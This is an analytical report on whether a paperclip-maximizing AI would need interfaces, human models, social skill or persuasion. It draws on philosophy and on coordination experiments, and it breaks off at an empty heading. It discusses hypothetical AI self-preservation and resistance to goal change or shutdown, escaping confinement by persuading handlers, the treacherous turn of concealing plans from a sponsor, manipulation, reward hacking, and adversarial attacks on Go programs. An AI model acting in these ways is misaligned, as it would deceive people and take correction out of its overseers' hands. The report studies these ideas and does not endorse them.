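# Whether a goal-directed AI system needs human-facing social capabilities

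## The question, the paperclip example and the terms

A goal-directed AI system chooses its actions by how far it expects them to advance an objective. The objective can be as narrow as making paperclips, the best-known example. A machine with that objective would still have to work in a world where people own the steel, run the power stations and can switch the machine off. The question is whether it would need to deal with those people, or even understand them. In this report, "human-facing capabilities" means a usable interface, a means of predicting people, social skill and persuasion. Anyone who expects harm from such a machine needs a threat model, which is an account of who or what acts, by which steps, and what could stop it. A threat model in which the machine persuades people calls for different defences from one in which it acts through factories or computer networks.

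A goal-directed system, as the term is used here, represents the state it is to bring about, predicts where each available action would lead, and chooses accordingly. A system can reliably produce a result without being goal-directed in this sense. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a piece of code that turns on the heat at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74. It keeps a room at about 73, although the number 73 may appear nowhere in the program.

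### The paperclip example

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published the paperclip example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The paper defines superintelligence as an intellect far better than the ablest people at almost everything, including social skills, scientific creativity and general wisdom. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does not qualify because it can only play chess. The scientific community does not qualify either, because it is too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and Bostrom notes that nobody can have a real-time conversation with it.

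Bostrom uses the paperclip example twice. He first uses it to argue that artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence might have serving humanity as its highest goal and no desire to revolt. It might just as well have a sole goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and it would then resist with all its might any attempt to alter that goal. Some pages later, he uses the example to illustrate how things could go wrong by accident. He imagines that a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and their machine turns first all of the earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

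Bostrom does not say how the paperclip machine gains control of the earth. Elsewhere in the paper he says that an unrivalled superintelligence could kill other agents, persuade them to behave differently or block their interference, but he does not say which of these the machine would do. Readers have since disagreed about how much social skill the example implies.

He is more explicit about why the machine would keep its goal, though he makes the argument about a friendly machine. Suppose its top goal is X and someone proposes replacing it with Y. The machine rates this proposal as it rates every other option, by the consequences for its current goal. Aiming at Y would bring about less X, so the proposal rates poorly. The same argument applies if X is making paperclips.

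Bostrom may not have been the first to use the paperclip example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told the writer Sam Harris in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018) that as far as he knew the idea was his, but that it could still be Bostrom's. His version has no factory. He says nobody at Google is dumb enough to build an AI and tell it to make paperclips. He worries that engineers will try to give a machine a sensible goal, fail for technical reasons, and end up with what amounts to a random one, which tiny molecular shapes resembling paperclips happen to satisfy best. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, credits Yudkowsky with the first mention. Its entry is now titled *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* because many readers had taken the story to be about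 a badly chosen instruction. The versions differ in how the machine gets its goal, but the machine then does the same thing in each.

Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines that part exactly. It gives the agent a utility function, a score for possible outcomes, that grows in proportion to the number of paperclips and to how long each one lasts. The function is U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ, where tᵢ is the number of seconds for which paperclip i exists. The agent evaluates the consequences of two actions, A and B, and takes A if the expected value of U is higher given A than given B. People do not appear in U, so they affect the agent's choice only insofar as what they do changes the expected number of paperclips.

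### Two ideas behind the example

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that almost every combination of intelligence level and final goal is possible in principle, a final goal being one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. It answers the objection that a machine clever enough to conquer a planet would not be foolish enough to fill it with paperclips. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a reader who thinks that true wisdom would rule out paperclips can still accept the thesis. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also claims only that the combinations are possible, which leaves open how hard it would be to install any particular goal. Yudkowsky,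 in the conversation that MIRI published, defends the thesis with a thought experiment. If a being from another dimension offered our civilization a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip, people would work out very good ways of making paperclips while still growing food and doing research. He argues that an agent that pursued paperclips for their own sake could be just as effective. He grants that humans themselves do not fit this pattern, since making a person smarter may change what the person values. The thesis concerns goals and overall intelligence, so it does not specify which particular abilities a paperclip machine would have.

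The other idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, concerns instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only because they help it reach something else. Bostrom claims that a few of these would help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses continued existence, keeping one's present final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Yudkowsky borrows an illustration from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine whose only instruction is to bring the coffee has a reason not to let anyone switch it off, because it couldn't then bring the coffee. Even a machine with a modest goal may keep using more resources. If it had to make exactly 32 paperclips, it could make them, use more resources to check the count, and then check again, as long as no other action had a higher expected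 value. Bostrom adds that an agent may gain little by seizing resources if it has rivals of similar power or lacks the technology to make use of raw matter. An agent may even have reason to change its own final goals if potential partners can inspect them and would not otherwise trust it to keep a bargain. Some instrumental goals involve people directly. In a short summary of both theses on the economics site Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky's list of a paperclip maximizer's aims includes persuading its programmers and gaining control of resources.

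These ideas together support a common argument that very capable machines with the wrong goals would endanger humanity's existence. AI Impacts calls that argument "suggestive but not watertight" in *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*.

### What "unfriendly" means

AI safety writers call a machine that takes cities apart for their iron unfriendly, even if it dislikes nobody. This usage goes back to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, where Yudkowsky uses "Friendly AI" for the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, by systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He adds that he does not mean a copy of the human friendship instincts, so the term depends on what the system does to people. An unfriendly superintelligence is therefore one whose goals do not include human welfare, even if those goals are not hostile. The Alignment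 Forum wiki entry *unfriendly artificial intelligence* gives the paperclip maximizer as its example of a machine merely indifferent to humanity.

A friendly AI, in the sense used here, looks after people's welfare in everything it does, whether or not it is polite or easy to use. In a conversation with Yudkowsky, Harris imagined a superhuman version of a personal assistant like Siri. It had "a very friendly, very human-like front-end", but its makers had left something important out of its goals. That assistant would be unfriendly despite its charm and ease of use. A machine with a bare command line and curt error messages would still be friendly if it looked after people's welfare in everything it did.

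### Four capabilities

A machine can have a pleasant manner without the other abilities that usually come with it in a person. In people these abilities mostly develop together, so anyone who met Harris's assistant would be tempted to credit it with all of them.

An interface is the channel through which a system exchanges information and commands with people or other software. A vending machine has a good interface that even a child can use, but nothing in the machine predicts what the child believes or wants. Bostrom also uses a vending machine to show how readily people attribute minds to machines, as when a customer complains that it is taking a long time to think about the hot chocolate.

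A human model is a system's internal means of predicting what people believe, want and will do. It can be as crude as a supermarket's ordering software, which forecasts how much ice cream shoppers will buy on a hot Saturday but cannot converse with them.

Social skill is the ability to deal with people successfully, which includes conversing, negotiating, cooperating and keeping their trust. An automated booking line has a little of it if it asks a caller to repeat an unclear name, suggests another time when a table is taken, and holds the reservation it promised. It does this without trying to change anyone's mind about where to eat. Social skill overlaps with persuasion, since most negotiation involves some of both, but much of it is finding out what people already want and fitting in with that.

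Persuasion is changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, honestly or not. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. A shopping site that displays "only two left" can hurry a customer into buying, even though the program behind the message may be unable to hold a conversation. The person who designed the page supplied any understanding of customers that went into the message. A machine can therefore influence people through a capability that belongs to the people around it.

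Observers can easily misjudge which of these a system has. Bostrom cites ELIZA, an early chat program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, as a very dumb system of the kind to which observers ascribe a good deal of intelligence. Bostrom also warns of the opposite error, in which people underestimate the complexity of whatever comes naturally to them, such as seeing and moving about.

### Three senses of "need"

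The claim that a paperclip machine needs one of these capabilities can mean quite different things.

The claim that an AI system needs social skills may only be about the definition of "superintelligence". Bostrom's 2003 definition includes outstanding social skills, so a machine without them is not a superintelligence, whatever else it can do. This doesn't predict how a machine will behave. Yudkowsky, in the conversation with Harris, makes a similar objection to the claim that a sufficiently advanced AI is nice "by definition". If an AI turned out not to be nice and started building a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures its energy, a defender of the claim could reply that this was not what he meant by intelligent, but the AI would keep building. Likewise, if a machine with no social skills covered the earth with factories, refusing to call it superintelligent would not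 remove them. Bostrom is less strict in the later paper, where he allows that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain.

Saying that the machine needs a capability can also be a claim of necessity, meaning that every plan by which the machine could reach its goal uses that capability. A single workable plan that does without it refutes the claim. Whether such a plan exists depends on what counts as reaching the goal, and "as many as possible" doesn't specify an amount. The machine might be able to make a million paperclips without a capability but need it to make a planet's worth, so a claim of necessity must specify the amount and describe the machine's surroundings.

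The claim may instead be about usefulness. The machine would do better with the capability, by enough to justify the resources it takes, and so would acquire it, or use it if it already had it. Bostrom treats cognitive abilities in general this way. He writes that their usefulness depends on the agent's final goals and its situation, and that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. His extreme case is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

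Formal decision theory has a measure for the usefulness of information, which Bostrom cites: the expected value of the best decisions an agent can make with the information, minus the expected value of the best it can make without. Information that will never affect a decision is worth nothing. The same subtraction works for a capability c:

V(c) = (best expected U with c) − (best expected U without c)

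The capability is worth having if V(c) is larger than the value of the resources needed to acquire and run it. It is necessary only if no plan available without c reaches the goal. A capability can be very useful without being necessary, as a car is for most people getting to work.

Much of the disagreement about the paperclip machine comes from mixing these senses. One person says that a superintelligence must be good with people, meaning that social skill is part of the definition. Another replies that nobody needs charm to run a factory, which is a point about necessity. A third says that any clever machine would learn persuasion because persuasion is useful. All three could be right without having answered one another. Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary describes this mistake under "conflate", where a philosopher argues from one meaning of a term and then applies the conclusion to another. Two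 examples are "Superintelligences have social skills, so the machine could not make its paperclips without them" and "a factory can run without conversation, so the machine would have no use for it".

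## How the paperclip example is read on social skill

Bostrom's 2003 paper gives the paperclip machine outstanding social skills by definition, but never shows it dealing with a person. The example therefore implies that the machine could persuade people, but not that it would ever have a reason to. Bostrom mentions superintelligences limited to one domain but sets them aside, so the paper does not cover a machine that excels at engineering but has poor social skills. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, thinks an AI might plausibly overpower humanity by surpassing people in a few strategically important domains, without being a superintelligence.

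### The passages in the 2003 paper

Bostrom expects the first superintelligence to be very powerful because it would plan better and could develop new technologies. He doesn't include persuasion among these reasons, but mentions it a little later as one of three ways to deal with other agents, along with killing them and blocking them. A machine that can kill or block its opponents doesn't need to persuade them, so the list counts against the claim that persuasion is necessary. It does support the claim that persuasion is useful, since a machine with all three options can use whichever takes the least effort.

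Persuasion comes closest to being necessary in the sentence after the list. Bostrom imagines a "fettered superintelligence" on an isolated computer that can reach the world only through a text interface, and suggests that it might get out by persuading its handlers to release it. He cites Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment as preliminary evidence. If the isolation holds, the system can reach a paperclip factory only if someone decides to release it. This need comes from the confinement, so a machine that already ran a factory would not have it.

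Bostrom also lists technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop. They include weapons probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power, and fine-grained control of human mood, emotion and motivation. A machine with such control could change what people want without persuading them or telling them anything.

The paperclip passage itself does not support any claim that a goal-directed AI system needs human-facing social capabilities. Bostrom mentions no owner, government or handler who stands in the machine's way, so readers have had to add these people themselves.

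### People as an audience or as raw material

In *Raising an AI Teenager*, a chapter on the fiction of Ted Chiang, Catherine Stinson retells the example with people the machine has to outwit. A factory's machine uses up the planet's resources, and nobody can stop it because it would "outclass humans in planning and persuasion". Planning appears in Bostrom's paper and persuasion is a fair inference from his definition, but Stinson makes one of his three options the reason the machine succeeds. She also considers a machine that works without human help, but it would have to automate every step of its supply chain, which she finds implausible. She therefore takes the machine's dealings with people seriously.

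In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom comes closer to treating people as material. He lists eliminating potential threats alongside acquiring resources as an instrumental goal, and a footnote applies both to people: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." On this account, a person matters to the machine as a source of atoms and perhaps as someone who could switch it off, neither of which requires the machine to hold a conversation.

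Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way*, an article from a site that explains ideas in AI alignment, gives the most extreme form of this reading. It addresses the arguments people invent for why a paperclip maximizer would spare them. One argument is that the machine would keep humans as trading partners because, by Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, both sides gain from trade. Trade would produce some paperclips, but the machine would get more by taking the humans apart and using their atoms for purpose-built paperclip producers. Another argument is that the machine would keep people for their varied experience of life. It would get more useful information by disassembling all the brains, archiving their contents, and simulating a much larger variety of agents. The article recommends forgetting that there is a mind to persuade and picturing a time machine that emits whatever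 signals lead to the most paperclips.

The comparison between trading with people and using them as raw material is sound if the system can do either. A program on a rented server, whose owner can cancel the account, cannot yet use people as material. Trading with them, or at least behaving well, may then produce the most expected paperclips. Bostrom writes in the 2012 paper that an agent might cooperate with people while that served its goal, and would turn on them once it expected to do better by destroying them. The system might therefore need people early on and later have no use for them other than as material.

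### What the 2014 book adds

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines an AI whose goal is to please its sponsor, and which discovers that the best way to do this is to turn him into a grinning idiot. If the AI already has a decisive strategic advantage, it can go ahead because attempts to stop it will fail. If it doesn't, it may hide the idea until nobody is strong enough to resist. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. To hide the idea, the AI needs a model of humans good enough to predict how the sponsor would react, and enough social skill to avoid arousing suspicion. This may take much less persuasion than escaping from a locked computer, because the sponsor already trusts the system and only has to keep trusting it.

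The book's discussion of malignant failure modes, Bostrom's term for failures that involve human extinction, contains surprisingly little persuasion. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary written for an online reading group, lists three kinds of malignant failure.

- **Perverse instantiation.** The machine satisfies the wording of a request in a destructive way. Asked to make people smile, it works on their facial muscles or their brain chemistry.
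- **Infrastructure profusion.** The machine turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense. The paperclip maximizer belongs here, even in the version that only has to make a fixed number.
- **Mind crime.** The machine mistreats morally relevant beings inside its own computations. It might, for example, simulate humans to learn about human psychology and then destroy them.

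The smile machine treats people as bodies to be adjusted, while the other machine simulates people to learn how they think. The summary also gives blackmail as a reason for such simulations. Bostrom therefore allows for a system that studies people closely without valuing them, although his paperclip example does not depend on one. An argument map of the book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, likewise counts humans among the resources that a superintelligence could bring under its control by "cognitive and physical means", wording that fits either reading.

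### Stinson's objection from understanding

If the machine defeats people by handling them skilfully, it must understand them. Stinson argues that this makes the story incoherent. Her argument can be set out in four steps.

1. To go on making paperclips, the machine has to prevent people from shutting it down.
2. If it does this by convincing or manipulating them, it must understand human intentions and communication very well.
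3. A machine that understood people so well would also understand that after some point they want no more paperclips, and that nobody meant the order as a top-level goal.
4. So a machine able to manipulate people into accepting its murderous plans would not carry out the order in the way the story requires.

Stinson poses this as a puzzle and leaves the last step to the reader. Her second step would require the machine to motivate and coordinate a human workforce, prevent sabotage, and keep receiving data about people who might behave unpredictably to avoid it. It would have to do this in every country and every language, because a group whose language it did not understand could use that language as a code for planning an uprising.

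The objection doesn't apply to a machine that wins with weapons or automated factories, since such a machine might understand very little about anyone. It applies to versions of the story in which the machine wins by persuading people. The more a version relies on persuasion, the more its teller must assume the machine understands people.

Bostrom accepts the third step. In the 2003 paper, he suggests that people could ask a superintelligence to help determine the "real intention of our request", so that clumsy wording would do less damage. He assumes that the machine could work this out. His disagreement with Stinson is over whether a machine that had worked out the intention would act on it.

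### Knowing what people meant and acting on it

The 2014 book contains a direct reply. In the version given in *Superintelligence 12*, someone objects that a machine clever enough to make everyone smile would know that its makers wanted people to be happy. The reply is that the machine does know this, but its goal is to produce smiles, not to do what its makers meant. Its true belief about what they wanted will affect its plans, perhaps by leading it to expect their objections, but does not become a goal.

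Bostrom's 2012 paper draws on David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also takes a desire. If Hume was right, no amount of insight into people's wishes would by itself make a machine want to fulfil them. Bostrom's case does not depend on Hume's view, because even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them.

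Dung applies the same distinction to morality. A superintelligence might give the best available answers about what one ought to do, and write excellent papers on ethics, while caring only about paperclips. Philosophers call such an agent an amoralist, and Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real examples. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it. Dung replies that this is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. These philosophers can deny that a machine sincerely judged killing to be wrong if it says so and then kills everyone, but their view doesn't rule out a machine that does this.

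The way manipulation works supports the reply. A con artist knows that his victim does not want to lose her savings, and he uses that knowledge to decide what to hide from her. In the second step, Stinson therefore assumes that the machine can understand what people want and act against it. It would be odd if the same machine could not also understand its makers' wishes about paperclips and act against them.

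The reply shows only that such a machine is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that high intelligence can be combined with almost any motivation, and the second is that it is almost equally likely to come with any of them. The con artist and the amoralist support the first claim but provide little evidence about how often training would produce a machine like them.

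### Systems trained to follow instructions

The reply is strongest when a written goal doesn't mention intentions, such as a count of paperclips or smiles. The machine then learns what its makers meant only as a fact about the world, which doesn't change its goal. A system trained to follow instructions could be different. If training gave it the goal of doing what the speaker meant, the intention would be part of the goal. A better understanding of people would then make the system safer, and Stinson's inference would hold.

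A reader in the *Superintelligence 12* discussion makes a related point about a machine told to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world. The reader argues that if the machine could not understand that condition, there would be no reason to think it could understand "make 10 paperclips" either. The reader concedes that an AI's original goals do not come as English sentences. This matters because a system can understand a sentence perfectly and still have been shaped to pursue something else.

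Whether training would produce the right goal is an empirical question, and Dung gives some reason for worry. He points out that developers train most state-of-the-art systems, including commercial language models, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward. This method can make a system excellent at maximizing almost any reward, including a badly chosen one. Some systems trained to play video games have learned to move in circles indefinitely because doing so collects points. An instruction-following system might similarly learn to produce answers that its raters approve of, usually by doing what they wanted but sometimes by only appearing to.

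Dung does not claim that games settle whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks from just any reward. If it could not, its abilities would place some limits on its goals. He also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's hypothesis, based partly on evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths, that learning to respond to morally relevant features and learning to respond to ordinary facts depend on each other. If Railton is right, a system that learned to deal well with people might also pick up moral abilities. Dung replies that a system can have such abilities without being motivated to use them for their usual purpose.

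### Two notions of intelligence

Stinson also objects that a machine flexible enough to continually outwit humans should be able to choose a different goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, extend this objection to the whole argument for existential risk. They reconstruct the argument from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each. The claim about losing control assumes general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The claim about goals assumes instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a goal that someone else has set. Because the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion does not follow from them.

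Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout does not save the argument that AI is an existential threat. People with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so a machine that exceeded people in every domain should be able to as well. A system with only instrumental intelligence seems too limited to be an existential threat. A chess program plays superbly but has no information about anything outside the board, not even what the pieces look like. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account that it runs on electricity and that its opponents have a psychology, which Müller and Cannon call widening the frame. An adult who lets a child win at chess also widens the frame, by considering what the game is for.

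Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and massively improved Go program. Defenders of the risk argument suppose that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances. Yet they also seem to suppose that it could not work out that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They see no reason why a system that can work out what is relevant to winning could not also work out that its goal deserves some reflection.

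Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that all intelligence can be regarded as instrumental. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, since being unable to would contradict the definition of superintelligence, but he leaves open how often it would do so. He expects such reflection to change the goal only rarely because, as Bostrom argues, the machine can judge a new goal only by its present one.

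Häggström also finds an ambiguity in the word "accessible". It can mean that a system is able to consider whether a statement is true, or that it is able to conclude that the statement is true. Greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the statement is false. To a machine that cares only about winning at Go, "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" means that the killing would make it lose games. The machine can consider this statement as well as any human can, but rejects it because it is also false.

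This answer depends on defining "utility" by the machine's own goal, and Häggström acknowledges that moral realists may object. He grants that his argument would fail if three contested claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that discovers them must act on them. He doubts all three are true but does not rule it out. Dung would grant less, because he thinks even a machine that could recite the moral truths might not be motivated by them.

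Müller and Cannon discussed their paper with critics in an online thread, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, where they wrote that, as they interpret the orthogonality thesis, an agent cannot consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than a world with more pain. A commenter replied that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it. The commenter is right about Bostrom's text, because his thesis places no limit on what an agent can think about. Müller and Cannon are attacking a stronger thesis than the risk argument needs.

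### Social skill without a change of goal

A machine that defeated people through social skill would be able to think about changing its goal, because it would have to predict operators who might decide they had enough paperclips and negotiators who might give up one aim for another. So Müller and Cannon are right that if such a machine could bribe people, it could also reflect on morality. But Häggström's answer shows that it could understand other people's reasons for changing their goals without sharing those reasons.

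A commenter in the same thread gives an example that uses ordinary human abilities. In it, you learn with complete certainty that everyone you know is in a secret prison, that the people around you are unconscious simulations, and that the real people will be tortured forever unless White wins a certain game of Go. You would bribe Black. You would also protect your reputation and keep your promises, because you might need the simulations' help. You would be using all your social skill on them without caring about them for their own sake. The example is less alien than it looks, since you would be doing all this for people you love, but it shows that keeping promises and building trust can serve a goal that has nothing to do with the people involved.

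Dealing with other agents can also give a machine a reason to change its goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maximizer, can read its source code, and demands that it adopt the same goal. The captor threatens to smash the maximizer and destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximizer refuses, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as large as Mount Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain, if it obeys. Obeying would leave more paperclips, so the maximizer rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that under some theories of rational choice it would refuse, because agents that give in to threats invite more of them.

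It therefore seems possible for a system to be general enough to defeat people and still keep its goal, if it has a definite final goal and judges every change by that goal. Bostrom stated this condition in 2003, writing that his argument for goal stability applies to a superintelligence with an explicit goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, but need not apply to humans, who may not have a top goal. A machine whose goals were less clearly structured might revise them as it learned. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with picturing this as a system's goal moving through a space of possible goals until it reaches a point where it stays. If orthogonality holds, most points in the space could be such points. If morality is objective and binding on every intelligent agent, there may be only one. There could also be a moderate number, and the system's final goal would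 then depend on its initial one.

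## When reaching a goal requires a model of people

The value of a human model to a paperclip machine depends on how people's actions affect the machine's results. As with any other capability, the value of a human model h, V(h), is the expected U of the best policy with it minus the expected U of the best policy without it. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation a system may meet.

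A system without h can still react to people, as a lift door does when it reopens after touching a passenger, without predicting anything about them. If running the model uses no resources, V(h) is never negative, because the system can ignore the model. The model is necessary only if no policy without it reaches the goal.

Games are convenient for testing whether reaching a goal requires a model of people. The rules define success, and researchers can train one program with knowledge of people and another without it.

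### Pure conflict between two players

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors is an example if a win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a tie scores 0. A player who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability is equally likely to win, lose or tie, so their average score is 0. This is true whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent is a champion or has studied the player for years.

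Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper then earns, per round:

½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.25

Equal mixing still earns 0 against this opponent, so V(h) is 0.25. All of that is extra gain, because equal mixing already protected the player from losing on average. Acting on the model gives up some of that protection, since an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round.

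Equal mixing is the Nash equilibrium strategy for this game. A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) explains that a player who uses such a strategy in a two-player zero-sum game will not lose on average, provided the rules favour neither side or the players alternate sides. In games more complicated than rock-paper-scissors, such a strategy also wins on average if the opponent makes mistakes.

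AlphaGo Zero is the best-known example of a program that mastered a two-player zero-sum game, Go, without any data about people. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes how DeepMind gave a neural network the rules and the positions of the stones and had it play against itself, starting with random moves. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations. Training then adjusted the network to match the moves the search preferred and to predict who would win. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which used human data and had beaten top professionals 60 games to 0 online.

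The team also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train. This comparison doesn't measure V(h) exactly, because nobody added a model of human opponents to AlphaGo Zero to see whether it would win by more. Still, AlphaGo Zero could beat the programs that had defeated the best human players, even though it had never seen a human game.

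But the guarantee applies to an exact equilibrium strategy, and training only approximates one. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and won more than 97% of games against it. Their programs won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, even though they did not play Go well. Human experts could learn the method and use it without a computer's help. The weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. Brown and Sandholm mention that in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, people with enough experience similarly learned to beat programs that had beaten top players. A machine that relied on an approximate strategy might do well for a long time and then lose to somebody who searched for its weaknesses.

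### Working towards a shared goal

Suppose a machine has to meet a courier at one of two entrances, A or B. Meeting at either entrance scores 1, and missing each other scores 0. Couriers go to B nine times in ten. A machine that has practised only with copies of itself and settled on A scores 0.1 on average, while one that predicts what couriers do goes to B and averages 0.9.

The safe policy here is to choose an entrance by tossing a coin, which earns 0.5 on average whatever couriers do. In rock-paper-scissors, the safe policy earns as much as anyone can expect against a competent opponent, but here it gives up nearly half of what was available. With n equally good entrances, a random choice earns only 1/n on average. A machine with no idea which of two entrances couriers prefer can expect no more than 0.5, so V(h) is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The machine that had settled on A would gain 0.8 by switching.

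Whether a machine needs a model of people depends on the success rate its goal requires. A machine that has to meet half its couriers can choose where to wait by tossing a coin, but to meet four in five it needs either a model of where they go or a designer who knew where they go and stationed it at B.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, make the same contrast with two small games in which an AI moves first and assumes a person will reply perfectly. An agent that wrongly assumes perfect play does better than expected against an opponent but worse with a partner. When the person makes a mistake, the AI gets 7 points instead of the expected 3 in the competitive game, and 1 point instead of the 8 it aimed for in the cooperative game.

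The researchers tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, and both earn 20 points for each soup. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained two imitations of a human player on separate parts of the recordings. One kind of agent learned to cook with the first imitation as its partner. Two other kinds learned without human data, either with copies of themselves or in a population of similar agents. The second imitation stood in for a person in simulated tests. The agents trained without human data did very well with partners like themselves but much worse with the stand-in. The agent trained with the first imitation did far better with the stand-in than they did.

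Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model outscored both others in three kitchens and about matched the better of them in the other two. The overall difference between the agents was statistically significant (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), but smaller than in the simulations.

The failures were often ordinary. In one kitchen, the self-trained agent used only the top pot and would stand waiting for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. In another, it acted as if everyone would walk round the kitchen in one direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by learning to work around such habits, which the simulated person could not do.

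A wrong model can also make a system perform worse. Carroll and colleagues gave the first imitation to a planning program, which relied on it to predict the stand-in. The stand-in behaved differently, and the program got stuck in loops. The best policy with a model can't be worse than the best policy without one, but a real program may keep relying on its model when the predictions are wrong.

### Knowledge of people or practice with many partners

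The agent in the 2019 experiment may have benefited more from variety than from knowledge of people. Imitations of people behave more erratically than self-trained agents do, so practice with them prepares an agent for a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because agents trained in a population should also have become more robust, yet they still did badly with people.

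Later experiments make it look more plausible. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played Overcooked with four agents. Only CoMeDi, an agent trained to handle many conventions, scored above the average of 3.25 that people reached with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The researchers also examined 5,000 situations from CoMeDi's games with these users and matched 2,349 of them to a single convention with a probability above 50%. No convention reached that level in the rest, so the agent's wide experience probably mattered as well as its fit with any one human habit. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports a similar benefit from practice with diverse, imperfect partners. An agent trained this way coordinated robustly with 40 people in 60-second games, though human-agent teams generally scored lower than teams of two agents.

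But the partners an agent practises with have to include some who want what people want. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes, although onion soup would score better. An agent that had practised with a pool of partners added onions to the tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. Its partners had pursued a high score in different ways, but none had preferred tomatoes. The proposed remedy is to add partners with such preferences to the pool, which requires somebody to know or guess what those preferences might be.

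An agent can also work out what kind of partner it has while playing. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes an agent that estimates its partner's strategy and adapts to it. In the study, 119 participants each played three four-minute rounds in a kitchen setting with different agents. The adapting agent scored significantly higher than two strong alternatives (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = 0.003), and participants rated it as more trustworthy than one of them. Its estimate of a partner's strategy is a small model of a person, though it covers only how that person plays in a four-minute round.

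These experiments therefore support the claim that an agent working with people needs some way of fitting in with what they do. They do not show that cooperation requires data about people, because the agent may get this ability from recordings, from practice with a wide enough range of partners, or from watching the person it is working with.

### More than two players

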